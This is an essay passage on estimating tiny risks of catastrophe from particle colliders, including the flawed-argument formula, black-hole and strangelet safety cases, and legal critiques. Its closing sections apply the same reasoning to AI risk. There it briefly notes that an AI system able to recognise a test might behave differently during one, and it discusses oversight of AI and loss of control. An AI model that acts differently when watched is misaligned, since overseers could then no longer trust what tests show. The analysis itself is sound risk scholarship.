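Kent had been making that last point since 2000: a bound is worth no more than our confidence in its assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made it into a general method. All three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really estimated P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability we want is

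P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that we give it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Suppose we also think that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. The second term remains even when a report declares a disaster impossible, because that only sets P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, to zero.

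When a safety argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower but could be much higher. For an ordinary risk, such as 10 per cent, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported, and the correction hardly matters.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C):

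P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The theory and the model can be inexact as long as they are adequate for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. Risk analysts more often distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about its inputs. That distinction leaves out both plain mistakes and failures of the background theory.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which heat flows out of the planet, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a sound theory but a bad model. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a calculation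 error. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

### How often do arguments fail?

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. One statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. Ord and colleagues judged from the hospital figures that one mistake in a thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk assessors.

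They then applied this thinking to the CERN paper, which needs about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step has a 10⁻⁴ chance of an error, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. They wrote that this would "easily overshadow" the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. But 0.3 per cent is the chance of a mistake, and it has to be multiplied by P(X | not A), the chance of a disaster if the argument is wrong, before it can be compared with the bound. The result exceeds the bound if P(X | not A) is more than about one in a million a year.

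"Probing the Improbable" cites RHIC as an example of a real flaw, saying the collider had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap and fixed it. The paper warns that their fix relied on a complex model of planet formation, but it doesn't mention that Kent had disputed the fix, though it cites his earlier paper on another matter. The example also makes the flaw look larger than it was, since the supernova bound never depended on our own survival. The full story would have strengthened the paper's case, because experts missed a problem and the published correction then contained a mistake of its own.

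Ord and colleagues acknowledged that the hard sciences may make fewer errors than biomedicine, but added that many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted their abstract on his blog in February 2009, under the title *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, one reader objected that collider safety papers get far more scrutiny than ordinary papers.

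The record of collider safety is probably a better guide than data from hospitals or retractions. Busza and colleagues withdrew their first remarks about margins of error. The CERN physicists overlooked short-lived strangelets in their paper. Tegmark and Bostrom's formation-date argument held up for only a few weeks. So many problems in so few papers suggest that an estimate of one flaw in a thousand is optimistic. However, none of these mistakes turned out to be hiding a danger.

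### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that CERN started up in 2008, prompted *Probing the Improbable*. It was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the main public fear was that it would make a black hole. The official reasons for dismissing this fear had changed over the years, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short range. CERN responded in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should lose energy. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory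 questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis.

Ord and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the LHC to be acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X) must be below 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second term of the formula alone must therefore be below that. They granted a P(not A) of 10⁻⁴, which they thought generous. Then

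P(X | not A) < 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.15%

If the chance of a flaw is 10⁻³ instead, the limit falls to 0.015 per cent. They admitted that nobody has much idea what P(X | not A) is, but thought that putting it below 0.15 per cent without a substantial argument was too bold. Without such an argument, they could find no plausible numbers that met the limit, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

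The final version, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research*. According to a summary on the Oxford Martin School's website, the paper concludes that the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates. But the main black-hole analysis gave no probability of disaster, so there was no figure for the risk to exceed.

### What if the argument is flawed?

The case now depends entirely on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. A reader of Schneier's blog explained why this might be tiny. If he published a proof that no pink unicorn would impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled would not be one in 10,000, because a flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. The formula allows for a tiny P(X | not A) but does not give its value.

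In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, suggested taking the number from what we believed before we heard the argument. We should return to that belief if the argument turns out to be worthless. Commenters there had used cosmic rays to put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as 10⁻²⁵. Alexander replied that someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument can let it reduce the probability by a factor of a hundred at most. The same rule explains why a ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players can be given a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If we have misunderstood the lottery, the mistake is as likely to help a particular player as to hurt them, so our estimate is still one in a billion.

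Suppose someone puts the danger from the LHC at one in a million before hearing any cosmic-ray argument. If they then have 99 per cent confidence in the argument, P(X) falls to about 10⁻⁸, or 65 expected deaths. That is well within the limit of 1,000, even though this person thinks a flaw is a hundred times more likely than Ord and colleagues allowed. Someone who starts at 1 per cent, with the same confidence in the argument, ends at 10⁻⁴ and should be alarmed. So the dispute is mostly about how plausible the disaster was in the first place.

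The same question decides whether the method would forbid us to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless either. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Another of Schneier's readers promptly invented the "pencilet". Perhaps the lowest-energy state of all matter is a pencil, and dropping one fast enough converts the universe. Give the physicists' objections a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, give pencilets a 10 per cent chance of being real if they are, and the probability of doom is 10⁻⁵. (That comes to 60,000 expected deaths. The reader made it millions.)

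The joke works because the 10 per cent is ridiculous. Nothing in physics points to pencilets, whereas a leading theorist seriously proposed strange matter. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it is a judgement about plausibility, which people have to make before they use the formula.

Does the method apply to itself? Ord and colleagues agreed that it does. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should take reports at face value. In their opening example the probability becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. (The preprint does contain at least one slip. It calls the lost spacecraft the Mars Climate Observer.)

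### Three arguments against black holes

Any argument could be wrong, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues found a good example in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), the analysis that CERN had commissioned.

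The safety argument starts from the quantum mechanical principle that a heavy object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. Nothing prevents a black hole made from two colliding quarks from decaying, because ordinary particles can carry away everything it contains. It should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Hawking's theory gives the same result, and physicists have since derived it in several ways.

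Suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most of them would start with an electric charge, since quarks have one. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, and electromagnetic forces would stop these inside the Earth or, for masses above about 7 TeV, inside the Sun. The Earth and Sun have both survived for billions of years, although the selection effect makes it safer to rely on other stars like the Sun. The black holes would therefore be dangerous only if they never decayed but did lose their charge. They could lose it through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles that neutralise the black hole. But that mechanism depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that had one without the other.

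They went on to suppose that nature works this way regardless. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow. How fast it grows depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), the black hole would take longer to do any harm than the Sun will last. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dense burnt-out stars that can stop even fast neutral black holes. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous value remains.

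The arguments about decay and charge are not independent, but the link helps the safety case. If some unknown principle keeps black holes from decaying, it probably also keeps them from losing their charge, and then the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. A mistake about the horizon, the surface from which nothing can escape, would be the exception, because Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself and the Schwinger mechanism works outside it. The argument from white dwarfs covers that case, and it relies mainly on well-tested physics at distances much larger than the black hole.

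The arguments for RHIC's safety were less independent of each other. Kent had warned that a mistake in the theory of strangelets could also undermine the observational bounds, and he knew of no published attempt to combine the theoretical and observational arguments.

Having several arguments also changes what "not A" means. It could mean a serious error anywhere in the analysis. In that case 10⁻⁴ may well be too low for P(not A), but P(X | not A) would be tiny because most such errors would leave the other arguments intact. If "not A" instead means that all the arguments fail together, P(X | not A) could be much higher, but P(not A) should be far below 10⁻⁴. Ord and colleagues praised the three-part design, but their LHC calculation used an error rate for single arguments and treated a flaw as if it left us with almost no idea of the danger. Even if all three arguments failed, the LHC could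 make black holes only if the extra dimensions existed and were within its reach, which most physicists thought somewhat unlikely. An estimate of P(X | not A) below 0.15 per cent is therefore easier to defend than they suggested, although CERN had not published one.

Johnson reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. This was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, not the chance that the LHC can make them. The figure holds only if the argument is sound.

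Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated Giddings and Mangano's analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and found an imperfection. Giddings and Mangano had given every black hole the lowest possible mass, which undercounts those slow enough for the Earth to trap. At 100 TeV this shortcut would count only about 50 to 70 per cent of them. This does not affect the verdict on the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano had already assumed that the Earth would trap some. For the larger collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov could rule out stable black holes that keep their charge, but could rule out neutral ones only if gravity becomes strong at an energy below 7.3 TeV. Above that, white dwarfs might not stop enough neutral black holes to serve as evidence of safety, and until astronomers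 have better data the case for safety would again depend on the theory that black holes evaporate.

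## Later use of the case, from legal critics to writers on AI risk

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge its risks. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for years, raised the related question of whom the experts are writing for. He compared the Jaffe review with LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report in which the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

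The fear was that a bomb would heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, and that the energy released would make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too. LA-602 compares the energy that fusion would supply with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses are larger, even on assumptions that favour a disaster. The physicists then admitted a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they asked for further work. (In Kent's paper the phrase appears as "distant probability", which is more soothing.)

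Yudkowsky considered this real analysis, because the physicists wrote for other physicists and worked through the calculation before they reached a conclusion. The Jaffe review, by contrast, opened with a six-page summary for the general reader and left the physics to appendices. Jaffe later told an MIT student that no scientist who understood the physics had ever seen the slightest threat, and that the committee was a way of taking other people's fears seriously. Yudkowsky called the review public relations. He found the cosmic-ray argument convincing and was not afraid of RHIC. But he worried that if a field could lose its funding by admitting to any risk, its members would get into the habit of treating every question about human extinction as a problem of calming the public. He concluded that an honest assessment would have to stay secret for fifty years.

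One of his readers thought that funding explained the difference better than secrecy did, because Teller's group could safely mention leftover doubts knowing the military would pay for the bombs anyway. Another pointed out that secrecy solves only part of the problem, since a society cannot decide whether to accept a risk it has not been told about. Others said that secrecy also excludes people who might catch the reviewers' mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that he had no general solution and claimed only that, other things being equal, a classified analysis is better than none.

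The history of the Jaffe review supports his critics. The conclusion he quoted uses the first version's wording. The revised version's concession about empirical limits is much like the admissions he admired in LA-602. The committee made that concession after outsiders read the report and complained, which they could not have done if it had been classified. LA-602 dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test, so its candour could not have delayed that test.

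### Three in a million

Talk at Los Alamos was less rigorous than LA-602. Sam Cohen, who later designed the neutron bomb, remembered a colloquium at which Teller said that the world was safe from his proposed hydrogen bomb by about a factor of ten. When someone asked how accurate the nuclear data were, Teller smiled and said they might be off by a factor of ten. Later measurements showed that the margin was far larger. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that shortly before the first test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic on the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. When Hamming said that the arithmetic was correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei react, the man told him to check only the arithmetic.

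The best-known number from the period is harder to trace. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago branch of the bomb project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. He said calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 gives reasons why the reaction should die out, but it does not give a probability or any basis for calculating one. In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In his view the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise, so it made no sense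 to speak of a probability.

Compton never corrected the interview, however, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. If so, the figure is poor evidence about the bomb, but it shows that Compton was apparently willing to run an actual risk of three in a million, not just to accept that as an upper bound. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing this against the war, and the magazine's readers do not seem to have objected.

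### The complaint of 2014

RHIC's safety report had assumed a ten-year programme. In February 2014, as the collider entered its fifteenth year, Johnson and a fellow legal scholar, Michael Baram, wrote in the International Business Times that a new review was needed. Congress had just set up a commission to examine the cost-effectiveness of the national laboratories, and Johnson and Baram wanted it to examine the risk of destroying the Earth too. They repeated the judge Richard Posner's criticism that the members of the 1999 committee either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or had a deep interest in the data. They added that upgrades would soon let RHIC produce collisions at twenty times the original design rate, and that the next run would include collisions at low energy.

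The last point came from the committee's own 1999 report, as Zyga (2014) noted in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* The committee wrote that theory suggests the most dangerous collisions are those at "considerably lower energy than RHIC". The collider normally ran at 100 billion electronvolts (GeV) for each proton or neutron in a beam. In 2014 it would run at 7.3 GeV for three weeks. Johnson told Zyga that he couldn't say whether RHIC was dangerous enough to shut down, only that the old assessment lacked independence and was badly out of date.

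The risk bounds are proportional to the total number of collisions, so a higher collision rate raises them only as collisions accumulate. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Big Chill Sets in as RHIC Physics Heats Up*, all of RHIC's heavy-ion running from 2000 to 2013 came to 15 inverse nanobarns, a measure of accumulated collisions, and the 2014 run alone might equal that. For gold nuclei, 15 inverse nanobarns is roughly 10¹¹ collisions, about half the number the committee had assumed for ten years. The early years had therefore not exceeded the assumption by much, if at all, but a single good year would now double both the total and every bound.

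The low energy is a more interesting objection, because it weakens the theoretical half of the safety case but strengthens the cosmic-ray half. Low-energy cosmic rays are far more common. Two beams at 7.3 GeV are equivalent to one beam of about 110 GeV hitting a stationary nucleus. Interpolating between the committee's figures for AGS and RHIC energies gives about 2 × 10²⁶ collisions between iron nuclei at that energy on the Moon, roughly ten thousand times as many as at RHIC's full energy. For the same number of collisions at RHIC, the lunar bound is then about ten thousand times tighter, though it still depends on the assumption that some strangelets made on the Moon would be slow enough to survive.

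There was also experimental evidence at low energy. In *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, Armstrong, Barish and colleagues had found no strangelets in a sample of about 30 billion of the most head-on collisions at the AGS, whose energy was lower still.

Brookhaven could have made these points in a page or two, but it does not seem to have answered Johnson and Baram directly. Its standing reply to such fears, *Black Holes at RHIC?*, relies on the 1999 committee and on Marburger's remark that nature has been making similar collisions for billions of years.

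Johnson wanted somebody to have the power to demand an answer. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), he pointed out that American regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, while the Department of Energy started RHIC after a report that called a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the destruction of the Earth comfortable. (He acknowledged in his footnotes that the committee had tightened that bound to 1 in 100,000 before the machine started.) Nobody outside the department could easily challenge its decision. The law under which people sue the government for injuries excludes officials' discretionary decisions and provides only money after the event, which would be of little use if the Earth were destroyed. The law on agency procedure has almost no provisions on an agency's own experiments. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before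 the question of igniting the atmosphere had become public.

His remedy is to let courts hear such cases without deferring to the agency. A judge without expertise in physics could not settle whether negative strangelets are stable, but could still ask who chose the reviewers and why they found 1 in 10,000 comfortable. Complete separation between reviewers and the field is harder to get. Sandweiss, a member of the 1999 committee, later helped to search for strangelets at RHIC, and it is hard to imagine anyone well qualified to serve on the committee who would have had no interest in that search.

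### Twenty-five quiet years

RHIC made its last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, on 6 February 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026). In the final run, one detector recorded 40 billion gold collisions. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reports that workers are now dismantling one of the two rings to make room for a new machine that will collide electrons with nuclei. Scientific American, which had printed the letters of 1999, covered the closure in *The last great U.S. particle collider is no more* and did not mention strangelets.

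Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for strangelets at RHIC and reported the results in *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*. A strangelet should have very little charge for its mass, so it would fly almost straight through the magnets that bend ordinary charged fragments away and hit a detector 18 metres from the collision. Neutrons reach the same detector, but a group of them spreads its energy over a wide patch, whereas a strangelet's energy would start from a single point. The team found no such narrow signal in 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions in 2004, all at full energy. The method could detect strangelets that lived for only a ten-billionth of a second, a thousandth of the lifetime needed to be dangerous.

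This was a search for a new particle, and its result is only weak evidence of safety. It set an upper limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per head-on collision on the production of the heaviest neutral strangelets considered. Head-on collisions are 4 per cent of the total, so over the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions that the committee had assumed, the limit would allow up to 3,600 strangelets (2 × 10¹¹ × 0.04 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁷).

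The Earth's survival is excellent evidence against a large risk from RHIC, if we set aside the problem that nobody would be here to observe the alternative, but it is almost worthless as evidence against a small one. If you thought it equally likely that RHIC's lifetime risk was zero or 10⁻⁵, seeing the Earth survive should lower your belief in the 10⁻⁵ risk only from 50 per cent to 49.99975 per cent, because survival was certain in the first case and 99.999 per cent likely in the second. To reject a risk of that size with the usual 95 per cent confidence, you would need to see about 300,000 Earths, each with its own RHIC, all survive. Our one trial is also unfinished, because in the CERN paper's slowest scenario a strangelet might take up to a billion years to destroy the planet.

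### From colliders to AI

Several people in the collider debate went on to write about AI, among them Bostrom, Tegmark and Toby Ord, the first author of *Probing the Improbable*. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues at MIT drew on the Los Alamos example to propose a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI with general human-level abilities will end with humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark put it at more than 90 per cent. The name is a poor choice if Bethe was right about where Compton's number came from.

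In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it. He criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He asks whether people who dismiss the danger have estimated the chance that they are wrong and checked that it is low enough for so large a risk. His argument is very close to that of Ord and colleagues, but it doesn't draw on colliders. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 while the engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100.

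Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. By Kent's reckoning this limit is extremely lax, because a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. The aviation rate is per flight, but it isn't clear whether the AI limit applies to each model, each year or the whole enterprise.

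The looseness hardly matters here because, as Price says, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A chance anywhere near 1 in 10, or even 1 in 1,000, would fail every test proposed for RHIC, including the asteroid test. So the question of how small a risk must be to be acceptable, which took up much of the collider debate, is mostly irrelevant to AI.

The formula for flawed arguments also affects larger numbers differently. For example, someone might have an argument about AI that they think has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and they would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent without the argument.

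| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 89.6% |

The confident dismissal changes most, with its figure rising about 5,000 times, while the moderate estimate barely moves. The prediction of near-certain doom comes down, and the chance of escape rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Anyone who uses the formula against people who call AI safe must therefore also use it against long chains of reasoning that end in disaster. The result in the first row comes almost entirely from the 5 per cent, which I assumed for illustration. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe as far-fetched as a pencilet would use a much smaller number.

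### What AI has in place of physics

Almost all experts on strange matter agreed that RHIC was safe. They had a theory that left wide margins, and natural collisions had been occurring on the Moon for five billion years without disaster. Leading AI researchers disagree about the danger of AI. They have no theory that predicts from a system's design and training what goals it will pursue once it is more capable than its makers, and no comparable natural record of such systems.

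The nearest substitute for the cosmic-ray argument is the record of AI systems already tested or in use. But N trials without a catastrophe support a bound of 1/N on the risk of the next trial only if it resembles them. AI systems meet this condition less well than gold collisions do, because developers change them to do things earlier systems could not. An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during one, which a gold nucleus cannot do.

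When people have no theory or trials to base a probability on, they often calculate it from a series of steps. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four chances to survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful for technical reasons, people ban it, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

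Grossi objects that the last two protections overlap. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI has acceptable goals. If half of the possible oversight methods fail for this reason, the fourth protection fails 75 per cent of the time, and the total rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4 per cent. Kent had similarly objected to treating the theory of strangelets and the observational bounds as independent.

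Then there are the protections that nobody has thought of. One more, again with a 50 per cent chance of failing, halves the original figure to about 3.1 per cent, and four more reduce it to 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the probability of doom a specific value or even a range. (Unknown ways for things to go wrong would push the figure back up.)

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to a record of similar past events or to an accepted theory, but neither exists for an AI catastrophe. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

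One reply is that an unreliable estimate of danger is not evidence of safety. Marburger's claim that nobody could assess the risk from RHIC gave him no grounds for calling it zero, and the same holds for AI. Price adds that decisions about new technology nearly always depend on rough and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is a decision too. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that AI is safe, and they favour measures that would be worth having across a wide range of risks, even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible. Disagreement remains over restrictions with serious drawbacks, such as a long halt to development, which may be justified if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent but not if it is one in a million.
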